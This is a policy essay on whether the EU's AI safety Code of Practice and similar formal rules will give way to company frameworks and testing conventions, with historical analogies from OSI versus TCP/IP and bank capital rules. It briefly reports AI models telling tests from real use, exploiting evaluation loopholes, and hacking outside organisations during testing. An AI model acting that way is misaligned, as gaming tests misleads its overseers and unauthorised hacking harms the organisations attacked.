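# Will Formal AI Safety Codes Be Displaced by Simpler Industry Practices?

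## Formal codes, company frameworks and what displacement would mean

AI safety codes are documents in which a public authority sets out how developers of the most advanced AI models must, or may, manage the gravest risks those models pose. The most detailed one so far is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The companies that build these models already had their own rules, which they can change more easily, and they and outside evaluators share testing practices that no authority prescribes. In computing, elaborate official standards have often lost to simpler rivals, a pattern the computer scientist John Sowa formulated as a "law of standards". Whether the same will happen to AI safety codes is still uncertain and depends partly on what counts as displacement.

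### Frontier models and the risks the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose and program code, answering questions in medicine or law, analysing images and operating other software. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Their statement opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. All three companies have since released much stronger models.

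Legislators cannot keep a list of names up to date, so they instead use the amount of computation that went into training a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an elementary calculation on a decimal number. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Computation is a rough guide to danger. The EU chairs wrote their chapter for some 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might cross the EU threshold within a few years. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

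The EU text requires developers to assess four main dangers for every covered model, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One is that a model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, either by guiding someone with no laboratory training through steps that used to take a specialist or by helping a specialist do more harm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices such help, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

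Cyberattack is another danger. A model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, including against critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said that its own had broken into three organisations during testing, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Incidents like these involve both cyberattack and loss of control. The remaining danger is large-scale manipulation, which means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what whole populations, or a few powerful decision-makers, believe and do.

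American state legislators left out manipulation but included crimes that a system commits on its own, such as extortion or theft. They also required that the harm involve the death or injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Who writes the rules

The EU Code is the fullest example of a formal code. The Commission appointed the chairs, who took several rounds of comment from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. The finished chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out ten commitments, each split into numbered measures, with a glossary and appendices. Signing is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the AI Act, the EU law behind the Code. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

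A signature makes that proof easier, but under the Code's objectives adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET therefore slightly overstates the benefit when it describes it as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will treat adherence as compliance. No company can amend the text on its own. The chairs asked the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. A company that breaches the Act's duties risks a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can bring a fine by itself.

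A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that British ministers encouraged companies to publish such policies before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Company staff write the framework, company leaders can rewrite it, and the company largely decides how detailed it is. Drawing on outside assessments from that period, CSET reported that hardly any company had defined how much risk it would accept, which left executives to decide at release.

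A company that ignored its own framework once risked little beyond embarrassment. That changed in California in January 2026, when the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. A large developer that departs from its published framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies design the safety practices under this approach because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

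Evaluation conventions are looser still. They are shared habits of testing models and reporting the results that no law or standards body prescribes, such as running the same benchmark questions as competitors or letting an outside group attack a model's safeguards before launch. Evaluators, academics and company test teams copy these habits from one another, and the habits change when enough people start doing something else. The details are in the test files and scoring scripts, and can be very fine. Nobody fines a company for ignoring a convention, though readers of its results may notice the omission. Conventions also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so last year's tests may miss a dangerous capability this year.

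These categories overlap because the EU Code bases its standard for model evaluations partly on current industry practice. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines that as going beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available.

### One release

Northmoor, an invented Californian company, has signed the EU Code and plans to release a model called N3 in Europe and America on Monday 1 March 2027. N3 is more capable than anything Northmoor has sold, and its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

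Under the Code, Northmoor does most of the work before launch. It must assess the four named risks and any others it identifies, and it may go ahead only if it judges them acceptable with a margin for error. The Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days of access to the model, so they should have N3 by 1 February. Northmoor must settle the final text of its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. By launch day, it should also give the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office accepts that Northmoor is acting in good faith, the company can provide an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after launch. If N3 later plays a part in a serious cybersecurity breach,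 Northmoor must file a first report within five days of learning of it.

Northmoor's own framework mainly affects its decision about filters. Suppose it allows a model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon to be sold only with filters on user inputs and model outputs. In early February, the tests cannot rule out such help. Northmoor is then committed to the filters, and launching without them would expose it to a penalty in California. Its managers could still change the threshold that month, but as a signatory of the Code, the company would have to record how and why it made the change and send the AI Office the new version.

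Convention fills in what the documents leave open, such as which hacking exercises to run. The test team picks the ones its rivals reported for their latest models, because a score on a private test would mean little to customers. It also gives an outside evaluator a version of N3 without the usual refusals, so the evaluator can see what the model can do. If N3 does badly on one exercise, convention alone would not stop the team from leaving the result out of its launch document, but the Code would require the company to include that result in the Model Report if it helps to explain one of the risks.

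### Replacement, dilution and absorption

The lighter practices could displace the code in more than one way, and they could also become part of it. The twenty business days of testing time can serve as an example throughout.

Replacement means the authority abandons the formal code and the lighter practice takes its place. For example, the Commission might withdraw the EU Code after most signatories had left it. Outside testers would then have as much time as companies usually allow, perhaps a week. This outcome most resembles the defeat of an official computing standard, and it would be publicly visible.

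Dilution means that the code stays in force, but officials and companies interpret and enforce it no more strictly than the lighter practice. The code would still mention twenty days, but only as a recommendation attached to a duty to give testers "adequate" time. If every company allowed a week and the AI Office never objected, a week would come to count as adequate. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. CSET complained that companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions.

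In absorption, the formal code adopts the lighter practice, adds to it and makes it binding. If companies and evaluators had settled on a good procedure for a week of outside testing, the Commission could write that procedure into the Code, extend it to twenty days and enforce it. California's legislators did something close to this when they took a document that companies were already writing, prescribed its topics and attached penalties. Lighter practices can also borrow from formal codes. METR's sample framework for a hypothetical developer draws mainly on a draft of the EU Code and secondarily on the common elements of companies' policies.

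Whether losing a formal code reduces safety depends on how far the code was ahead of ordinary practice and whether practice has since caught up. CSET judged in July 2025 that the EU chapter went far beyond what companies were doing, so replacing or diluting it then would have removed a good deal of protection, at least on paper. But the drafters also wrote that a company that can show equal or better safety by more efficient means deserves recognition, and that others should consider adopting its method.

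### Why the question is open

There is little evidence yet on which outcome is under way, because the rules are new and, at the start of December 2026, the record of enforcement covers only four months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission gained those powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU authorities, had found supervision "very cooperative" until then.

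Officials are also still working out what the text means. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offered a legal analysis of one commitment, on who inside a company answers for risk, and a detailed checklist. Such a checklist could make a vague duty easier to enforce, or it could become the most that any company does. Signatories also have a say in how the Code is interpreted, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The Commission says the taskforce exists to help apply the Code coherently. A short-handed AI Office will find it easier to accept what companies already do. McNeil reported that the Commission is adding 38 people to the office. The research group Pour Demain found projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030, a finding cited in Lawfare's *How Much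 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

US rules are newer still, and California's may soon change. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require frameworks or independent audits until 2028. California has yet to settle how detailed a company's framework must be, one of the early choices that Ziosi and colleagues expect to shape the system for years. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November 2026 a state report recommended that California set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Weeks later the state's attorney general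 and a state senator introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). If legislators adopt these proposals, California, the first state to make company-written frameworks binding, will have moved towards a formal code of its own.

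## Why simpler standards often win

In March 1991 John Sowa, then at IBM, emailed a committee that was trying to let computer programs share stores of knowledge. He had noticed a pattern in how the standards projects he worked on ended. He later wrote in *The Law of Standards* that when a major organisation develops a new system as an official standard, the main result is "the widespread adoption of some simpler system as a de facto standard". His email gave four examples.

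| Intended standard | Who was behind it | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|
| PL/I, a universal programming language (mid-1960s) | IBM and its user group, SHARE | Fortran (1957) for science, COBOL (1960) for business |
| Algol 68, a language for academic computing (1968) | IFIP, an international federation of computing societies | Pascal (1970) |
| Ada, a language for systems programming (1980) | US Department of Defense | C (early 1970s) |
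| OS/2, an operating system for personal computers (1987) | IBM and Microsoft | Windows (1985) |

Sowa attributes the success of simpler standards to delays in the official ones. An organisation starts a large standards project only when many people already feel the need for one, and the announcement makes more people aware of that need. Because the work takes years, people with urgent problems look for something they can use sooner. By the time the official version arrives, they have programs, training and colleagues that depend on the alternative.

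Sowa acknowledged that official standards can succeed, with examples ranging from screw threads to the grain sizes of wheat. But most of the successes refined interfaces that already worked well in practice, while most of the failures were new designs that a committee declared standard before anyone had built, tested and used them. The later history of Sowa's own examples fits this pattern, since standards bodies eventually adopted Fortran, COBOL, Pascal and C after programmers had used them for years.

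If that is right, the length of an AI safety code matters less than how much of it companies had already tried. California's law does better on this measure than the EU chapter, because it made an existing company document binding, while the EU chapter called for much that companies were not yet doing.

### How well the law holds up

Sowa chose his cases from failures. A fair test would also count official designs that caught on. European telephone administrations designed the GSM mobile phone system in committee during the 1980s, and it spread to most of the world. COBOL, one of Sowa's simpler winners, came from a committee that the US Department of Defense convened in 1959. PL/I and OS/2, which lost in his account, were company projects that no government or standards body had adopted at the time.

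The dates are also a problem for Sowa's argument. Fortran and COBOL came before PL/I, so PL/I cannot have led to their creation. Sowa noticed this and replied that the use of both languages grew greatly just as PL/I appeared, but computer use in general was also growing fast in the 1960s. C and Windows were also older than their official rivals, so Pascal is the only winner that came second. The cases support a more modest claim, that an ambitious new system seldom replaces one people already use. This still matters for AI because the first company frameworks are older than the EU Code.

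People also tend to call a standard "simpler" after it has won. C is simpler than Ada for someone writing a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, but not obviously simpler for someone trying to write a large program without mistakes.

Sowa thought the best evidence for such a law would be a successful prediction. In 1995, after Bill Gates had set out a vision of "Windows everywhere", Sowa predicted that the Linux interface would replace the Windows one, which would survive only in old applications. This was half right. Linux runs most web servers, the largest supercomputers and, inside Android, most of the world's phones, and Microsoft has made Windows able to run Linux programs. But Windows is still the most common desktop system, and developers still write new programs for it. It is also unclear whether the law implied the prediction, since Windows was the simpler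 system that won in Sowa's fourth example. The law fits computer networks better, where the official design, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), lost to the simpler TCP/IP after Sowa had sent the email.

### Network effects, committees and delay

Economists explain that a standard's early lead can last because of network effects, meaning that each user benefits when others use the same standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, distinguish direct effects, such as being able to exchange messages with more people, from indirect effects, in which having many users attracts more suppliers of programs and accessories.

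The choice of a standard can be treated as a small game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms each earn €10 million if they use the same technology and €4 million if they use different ones. A firm earns another €2 million if the shared technology is the one it prefers. If both use technology A, the firm that prefers B earns €10 million. Switching alone would cut that to €4 million, so it stays. The same holds if both use B, so either outcome is stable once reached, even though one firm would earn more under the other.

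With thousands of users, the same reasoning makes a market "tip". Once one standard is clearly ahead, newcomers choose it because others have, and its lead grows. The expectation that a standard will win can be enough to start this, so rivals compete for early buyers and try to look like the likely winner. Simplicity helps mainly because it saves time. A specification that a small team can implement in a few months gains users while a richer one is still in draft, and after the market has tipped, the richer one must be good enough to make switching worthwhile for everyone. Economists disagree about how often this leaves people with an inferior product. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence for it in 1990, and Farrell and Simcoe think natural experiments that could settle the question are hard to find.

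*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) presents a mathematical model of how firms agree on a standard, in which committees do better than Sowa's law would suggest. Firms can negotiate in a committee before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, or one firm can commit in the market and hope the others follow, at the risk that two firms commit to different technologies. The committee is slower but reaches agreement more often, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixture, in which firms negotiate but remain free to go ahead alone, does better still. However, the firms in this model choose between existing technologies, whereas Sowa's committees were still inventing theirs and outsiders were free to use something else.

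Committees also slow down when money is at stake. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, from 1993 to 2003, when business moved onto the internet. Simcoe measured the private-sector share of participation in each working group and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The control group was IETF documents that go through the same steps but do not become endorsed standards, so companies have less reason to fight over them.

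In Simcoe's 2010 draft of the article, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the control documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, adding nearly eight months to a typical standard. Other estimates ranged from 4 to 12 days per point. The effect was larger in the newer, higher-level parts of the internet's design, where companies were still competing for position. Some of the delay may have been useful, since proposals improve while people argue, and Simcoe did not try to measure whether users ended up better or worse off. The IETF, home of TCP/IP, the simple rival that beat OSI, slowed down once large companies had something to lose, despite its informal way of working.

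*Why Standardization Efforts Fail* (Cargill, 2011) lists six kinds of failure, one of which is "feature creep". Cargill had worked in the field for more than 25 years, including time in charge of standards at Netscape and Sun Microsystems. In feature creep, a company offers its support if the draft includes a small feature that its own product already has. After ten such bargains, the specification is bloated or does not work, and everyone is tired of it. Some companies do this deliberately, adding requirements that are each reasonable until the standard misses its market. One remedy is to divide the work. When three powerful camps could not agree on a single standard for local computer networks, the engineers' association IEEE gave each technology its own committee.

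Waiting for practice to settle is also risky, because a standard can be outdated by the time it is published. Around 1993, a group backed by Sun began documenting the Windows 3 interface so that other companies could copy it. The standards body Ecma published the result in December 1995, but by then Microsoft had moved on to Windows 95, and the market ignored the document. A code for testing AI models could also be ignored, since test methods become outdated about as fast.

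Cargill also thinks outsiders misjudge failure, because participants want different things from a standard. Sun submitted its Java programming language for standardisation twice and withdrew it both times. In Cargill's view Sun still gained, because the prospect of a Java standard held back competitors for three years while the language spread. An AI company could similarly gain from a code it does not much like, if the drafting delayed something stricter.

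In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. They find that a neutral party can improve on this by breaking deadlocks, even without knowing which proposal is better. The independent chairs of the EU Code had a similar role, since they could finish the text without the companies' agreement.

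### Why safety rules lack this pull

Nearly all of this reasoning assumes that users gain by matching one another. Simcoe calls compatibility standards "self-enforcing" for that reason. An email program that ignores the shared format cannot deliver mail, so no inspector has to check that it complies. Rules for a shared resource that people can overuse, such as a fishery, do need monitoring and enforcement. Farrell and Simcoe estimate that roughly 43 per cent of American national standards concern compatibility, and much of the rest deals with safety and performance measurement.

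Most AI safety rules do not give companies the benefit of compatibility. Suppose that Northmoor, the invented company from the previous section, gives outside testers twenty days with its model instead of a week. The model will not work any better with other companies' software. If rivals also allow twenty days, Northmoor's only gain is that they no longer undercut it. Most of the people a misused model might injure are not customers, so their safety does not affect what customers will pay. Evaluation conventions are a partial exception, because a company gains from running the same tests as its rivals when buyers compare the scores.

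Rob Gingell, chief engineer at Sun, observed in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, that a standard is as strong as its enforcement mechanism. Compatibility standards rely mostly on the market for enforcement, while safety standards rely largely on penalties, and a company can weigh the likely cost of those penalties against the cost of compliance.

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine under the EU's AI Act of 3 per cent of that, or €300 million. Following a detailed code costs the company €25 million a year, while a light practice of its own costs €5 million. The code removes the risk of a fine, but the light practice does not count as compliance. The code is therefore worth the extra €20 million a year only if the yearly chance of the full fine is greater than one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent.

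The next table keeps the extra cost at €20 million and varies the rest. The smallest company faces the Act's fixed maximum of €15 million, which is more than 3 per cent of its turnover.

| Turnover | Fine | Yearly chance of a fine above which the code pays |
|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | €3 billion | 0.7% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 6.7% |
| €10 billion | €75 million, a quarter of the maximum | 26.7% |
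| €1 billion | €30 million | 66.7% |
| €400 million | €15 million | Never |

Smaller companies would probably spend less than this on compliance, but the law still gives large companies a strong reason to follow the detailed code and new ones very little.

The result depends heavily on what officials accept. If the AI Office accepted the light practice as good enough in half the cases where it might have imposed a fine, the €10 billion company's threshold would double to 13.3 per cent. If it always did, no fine could make following the code worth the money. But the Commission can also keep a model off the European market, and if that would cost the company another €500 million in lost profit, the threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent.

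Companies have some reasons to follow a code, such as pressure from staff and customers or their own fear of an accident. But when a company weighs the costs and benefits to itself, it leaves out most of the benefit, which goes to outsiders. Suppose extra testing costs €20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident costing outsiders €10 billion by half a percentage point. The testing is then worth €50 million a year to outsiders, but none of that enters the company's accounts unless fines or lawsuits put it there.

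Because safety codes lack network effects, they would also decline differently from networking standards. A networking standard can disappear quickly because it becomes less valuable to its remaining users as others leave. A safety code still protects people when only some companies follow it, though those companies bear a cost that their rivals avoid. A neglected code can therefore stay in force for a long time, and it is more likely to be diluted than replaced.

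### Winning adoption and protecting people

Sowa's law is about which standard people adopt, and a standard can spread without making anyone safer. Sowa pointed out that C violated nearly every one of Ada's design goals. Ada's designers wanted the compiler to catch programmers' mistakes, whereas C leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and their errors have been a major source of security holes ever since. C still won because it was quick to port to new machines and put few restrictions on programmers.

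There is evidence from banking that a simple rule can protect better than a complex one. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by the total value of the bank's assets. The complex measure first scales each asset by its estimated risk. A bank with €30 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 3 per cent. If its models put the average risk weight at 20 per cent, its risk-weighted assets are only €200 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 15 per cent, which makes the bank look much safer.

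*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, traces how the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank capital, grew more complex. The first, in 1988, had 30 pages and five risk weights. The second, in 2004, was 347 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616. From 1996 large banks could use their own models for some of the capital calculations, and by 2012 a large bank might be estimating several million parameters, often from data covering less than one full crisis cycle.

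Haldane and Madouros then asked which measure would have warned of the financial crisis. Their sample was about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. When they put both measures into one statistical model, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

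The result reversed among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor and the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed some of them into riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. Alternatively, risk may be easier to estimate for small, simple banks.

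A further experiment favoured simpler models even among small banks. It compared a model that used five indicators of a bank's health with several models that used one indicator each. Each model was fitted to random samples of the small banks and then used to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every single-indicator model. With 1,000, it still did worse than the model that used only the bank's liquid assets. A model with many parameters and little data fits chance patterns in its sample that do not recur.

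Later work supports a limited version of the finding. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and similarly found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both measures mattered for smaller ones. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, concluded that simple methods can sometimes beat complex ones for setting capital requirements, particularly when data are scarce. The third Basel Accord kept the risk-weighted rules and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent as a backstop. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to get through the crisis.

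This does not support the lighter practices in AI, because supervisors impose the leverage ratio and banks cannot rewrite it. A company's safety framework is short, but the company chooses both the measure and the limit, which makes the framework more like the banks' internal models than like the leverage ratio. The computing threshold is the nearest equivalent in AI law, but it determines only which models the rules cover. AI also has no record of disasters comparable to the 37 bank failures. Scarce data is a reason to prefer simple rules, but it also means that nobody can yet check which simple measure would have given a warning.

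## Computer networks: OSI and TCP/IP

When Sowa sent his email in March 1991, US government agencies had been required for seven months to ask for OSI when they bought networking products. The government withdrew the requirement in May 1995. By then TCP/IP, which the internet still uses, had become the de facto standard.

### What the two sets of rules were for

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. Engineers on the OSI and TCP/IP projects wanted to fix this with common protocols, the rules that machines follow when they communicate. A protocol specifies, for example, what to do when part of a message goes missing. Both projects relied on packet switching, in which a computer cuts a message into small blocks and sends them separately, and the receiving computer reassembles them.

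TCP/IP takes its name from its two main protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet and passes it from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, where it puts packets in order and resends any that go missing. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) covered these functions and many more, in seven layers. Cables belonged to layer 1, transport protocols like TCP to layer 4, and applications such as email to layer 7.

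Engineers disagreed about how a network should carry packets. Telephone companies and IBM wanted virtual circuits, which set up a connection before any data flows, as in a phone call. Researchers around the French engineer Louis Pouzin wanted datagrams, which travel independently, like letters. In 1975 an international group of researchers proposed a datagram standard to CCITT, the international telecom standards body. The telephone engineers who dominated CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested, according to the historian Andrew Russell (*The Internet That Wasn't*, 2013). The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, gave up on international committees and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which had built an early packet network called the ARPANET. There Cerf and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small circle of contractors.

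### OSI from committee to standard

In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to set up a committee on networking. They wanted rules that any manufacturer could follow, partly so that smaller companies could compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. ISO appointed Charles Bachman, an American database expert, as chairman. Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting, a three-day session that began on 28 February 1978. Delegates from the same country often wanted different things, and IBM, which was selling its own network design, sent skilled people to steer the talks. John Day, a US delegate, later wrote that IBM skilfully manipulated the quarrelling delegates.

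Bachman then formed an alliance with CCITT. The computer engineers wanted datagrams, the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, and neither side gave way, so they put both designs into OSI as options. Day (2026) recalls in *The Great Debate*, an email to an internet history mailing list, that the US delegation had to threaten to pull out to get datagrams into the reference model at all. Day says that when the two bodies decided to work together, he predicted OSI would fail.

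Options make a standard longer, and they allow two manufacturers to follow it and still build products that cannot connect. Buyers therefore needed another document, called a profile, to specify which options to use. Profiles multiplied too, and one OSI protocol for managing networks had at least nine, according to *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) Transition Strategy* (Laxen, 1993), a thesis by a US Navy officer.

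ISO published the seven-layer reference model in 1984. The model was an outline, and each protocol within it still had to pass through four drafting stages, with committees arguing over details as small as whether to write "will comply" or "should comply". Governments and large computer companies backed OSI anyway. In 1985 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, compared TCP with its OSI counterpart, TP-4, and found few functional differences. It recommended that the Defense Department adopt TP-4 alongside TCP at once and eventually use only OSI. The National Research Council (1985) expected commercial products "soon". The department accepted the advice but noted that nobody was selling such products yet, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*.

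By 1989 even OSI's supporters had lost patience. Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk in Europe called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

### A purchase mandate without products

The US government wrote its own version, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published it in August 1988, and from 15 August 1990 federal agencies had to specify it in their purchases. *GOSIP Overview*, a 1991 guide, described the standard as "compulsory and binding".

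Agencies had plenty of ways to avoid the rule, as Cerf and Mills (1990) told internet engineers in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* the month it took effect. The rule covered only new networks and major upgrades, and only "where feasible". Agencies could also buy other protocols for the same network. The head of an agency could waive the rule if it would stop the agency from doing its job or cost too much, and NIST was not responsible for enforcing it.

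The first version of GOSIP covered only email and file transfer. Agencies that wanted remote login had to wait for the second version, which made it compulsory from October 1992. Meanwhile, suppliers of Unix, an operating system common in universities and research, were shipping Telnet, a TCP/IP program for remote login. ISO had not finished its standards for directories, network management and some kinds of routing. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) told buyers that everything it described was on sale or "close enough to market" for vendors to offer. More than two years later, Laxen found that a lack of products would force agencies to run old and new systems side by side for a long time. The ISO committees had also deliberately accommodated no technology but their own. GOSIP gave no guidance on moving an existing network to OSI.

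Even OSI's promoters ran into the shortage. The Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit body that tested OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its own internal network in 1987 because its supplier, Sun, did not yet support OSI, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. Dave Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, an email responding to Russell's article, recalls that ISO itself bought TCP/IP from him when he was managing the development of commercial networking software. ISO's IT manager said this was the only way to meet the requirement the organisation had set. Crocker also recalls asking customers what help they needed in moving from TCP/IP to OSI, and learning that they wanted help moving from OSI to TCP/IP.

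In Crocker's words, "OSI created the market demand; TCP/IP satisfied it." The mandate specified what buyers should ask for and may have encouraged some suppliers to start work, but it could not supply the missing standards or finished products, or give agencies anyone to exchange OSI mail with.

Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, wrote that the people who had to get networks working had been "voting with their designs" for some time. A panel of nine federal agency staff concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (Federal Register, 1994). Milo Medin of NASA, a panel member, told internet engineers in March 1994 that the battle had ended long before. American organisations that commented on the panel's draft favoured it by two to one, while comments from abroad were three to one against it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards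 Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) dropped the government's OSI requirement and let agencies choose among open standards, including those of the IETF.

GOSIP was therefore diluted before it was replaced. It stayed in force for almost five years while government use of TCP/IP kept growing, and then NIST changed the rule to match. An AI safety code could follow the same path if it required a test that nobody had yet devised, because officials would have to excuse companies from the requirement until the test existed.

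### Who paid for the winner

TCP/IP gained its early users through US government support. In the early 1980s the Defense Department adopted it as a military standard and paid universities and a contractor, BBN, to write versions for popular operating systems. DARPA (formerly ARPA) funded the inclusion of TCP/IP in the University of California's version of Unix in 1981 and Sun's distribution of the source code in 1982, according to the NIST report *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996).

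On 1 January 1983 the agency stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Noel Chiappa recalls in *OSI stack* that these contractors included the leading computer science departments in the United States, and that a federal committee later steered NASA and the Energy Department toward TCP/IP too. The National Science Foundation funded regional networks from 1985 and a national backbone to link them in 1987, all running TCP/IP.

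The US government thus issued two networking mandates within eight years, and only the first worked. The agency that gave the 1983 order ran the network, funded the people on it and had already paid for the software, while NIST controlled none of these in 1990. The contest also fits Sowa's law less neatly than it first appears to, because TCP/IP was an official Defense Department standard years before it became the de facto standard for everyone else.

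Private companies did much to spread TCP/IP. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022), a history of the period, argues that start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco deserve more credit than they get in accounts centred on government money. In August 1986 Dan Lynch, who had helped manage the 1983 switch, brought the designers of TCP/IP together with representatives of 65 equipment vendors. The next year, a marketing manager at one of the vendors complained that the OSI side had large budgets and no product, while TCP/IP had five to six times as many customers and vendors and was backed by "Dan Lynch and his answering machine".

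### Why OSI lost

Russell blames OSI's openness, which let any interested party join the design work, including companies that gained from delay. Crocker thinks the main lesson is instead how each side handled its members' wishes. OSI committees tried to include everything any member wanted, while internet engineers built the features that all members wanted, released them and added more later. Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, adds that OSI committees sought unanimity, whereas the IETF needed only "rough consensus" and could go ahead over a minority's objections. IETF members also tended to build prototypes while writing standards.

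Price was also a factor. Anyone could read the internet specifications for free, but ISO sold its standards on paper. Day, who defends much of OSI's engineering, calls ISO's approach stupid, because ISO was used to selling a company one copy of a standard and now every engineer needed one. In the online edition of Russell's IEEE Spectrum article *OSI*, Marc Levilion of IBM France describes the choice between a free system that "you just have to load" and a more complete but expensive one.

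Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, finds Russell's history accurate but too focused on the standards process. The average user, Chiappa writes, "didn't give two hoots" about duplicated protocols or committee procedure and joined the network that already had the most people on it. This is the network effect described in the previous section.

The timing supports Chiappa. Berkeley's Unix included TCP/IP, and the ARPANET had switched to it, before ISO had published even its outline of OSI. Committee politics still matters because it kept OSI off the market while the TCP/IP network grew, and because the unresolved quarrel over datagrams made OSI more complex. Complexity by itself seems a weaker cause. If TCP and TP-4 differed little in function, TCP's great advantage was that people were already using it.

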